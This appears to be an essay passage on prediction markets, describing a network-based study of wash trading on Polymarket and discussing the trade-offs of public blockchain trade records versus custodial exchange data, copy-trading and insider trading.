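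Researchers at Columbia University and Barnard College, including Rajiv Sethi, searched every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025 for wash trading (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*). Their method relies on the fact that wash traders rarely keep a position until the event. It first scores each wallet by how often the wallet closes the positions it opens. Honest market makers also score high, so the method then repeatedly averages each wallet's score with those of the wallets it trades with. This lowers the scores of market makers, who deal mostly with people who hold their shares, while wash traders keep high scores because they deal mostly with each other. When the scores stop changing, the method flags trades between two high-scoring wallets.

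Sirolly and colleagues flagged nearly 25 percent of all volume and 14 percent of the 1.26 million wallets for suspected wash trading. The share of volume flagged peaked at almost 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by May 2025 and was back at about 20 percent in October 2025. It was 45 percent in sports markets, 17 percent in election markets and 3 percent in cryptocurrency markets. These are estimates, since nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check them against, but the researchers also found direct transfers of money and matching display names within the large clusters of wallets.

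Polymarket charged no fees at the time and let anyone open many wallets without identification. Traders also expected the company to distribute its own token, probably in proportion to past activity, which gave them a reason to inflate their activity. None of these conditions results from leaving customers in control of their money. Sirolly and colleagues cite an estimate that wash trading makes up more than 70 percent of reported volume on unregulated custodial cryptocurrency exchanges, where the exchange itself may want to inflate its volume.

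Wash trading doesn't necessarily distort the price, since the trader wants to end with the same position he started with. If an outsider intercepts one of his trades, he usually loses money. But the fake volume misleads people who treat volume as a sign of reliability, and Polymarket's home page ranked markets by their volume over the previous day. Clinton and Huang found that busier markets weren't more accurate after controlling for the type of question, and fake volume may be part of the reason.

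### A public record of every trade

Outsiders could do this study only because Polymarket's trades are public. For Mt. Gox, researchers had to wait for a leak of the company's records, which showed that customers trading with themselves made up 1.4 percent of volume between 2011 and 2013. Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf its election trades without names. Relying on the company doesn't seem to have hurt their paper, but a custodial exchange decides who gets its data, and it has little reason to help anyone who suspects it of inflating its volume.

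The public record also helped people interpret a price while the election was still going on. In October 2024 Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained Polymarket's high price for Trump. Observers had noticed several accounts buying in a similar way, and a reporter found the man behind them, who was betting on his own judgement. Sethi withdrew the suggestion two weeks after making it. During the 2012 campaign, outsiders could see that Intrade's price was odd but had no list of trades to help them work out why.

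A custodial exchange can collect information that a blockchain doesn't record. Kalshi's data included each trader's age, sex and area of residence, which let Crane and Strumpf test whether people bet on the candidate their neighbours supported. Traders who made more than 100 trades didn't, and they accounted for 93 percent of the volume. A blockchain wallet doesn't show its owner's age or home address, and one person can own thousands of wallets. Polymarket's public record also omits offers that nobody accepted.

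Publishing every trade may reduce the information in the forecast. A trader who has studied a question carefully earns money by buying before others reach the same conclusion. If others can watch her wallet and copy her trades within seconds, the price moves before she has bought all she wants, and she has less reason to do the research next time. Copying also brings her information into the price sooner, so it improves accuracy at first, but its long-run effect could go either way. She can hide by spreading her trades over many wallets, but that also makes the record less useful to researchers.

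The same trade-off applies to insiders. Rahman and colleagues ask whether researchers can identify insider trades from blockchain data with reasonable precision, and whether markets with more such trades are more accurate. They describe a Polymarket question from October 2024 about whom a television documentary would name as bitcoin's inventor. It attracted $44 million of trading, and the price mostly responded to true leaks and not to forged evidence. There was no obvious sign that anyone who had worked on the film was betting, and the director had advised his team not to. If many insiders had bet, the price might have reflected the answer days earlier, at the expense of everyone who bet against them.
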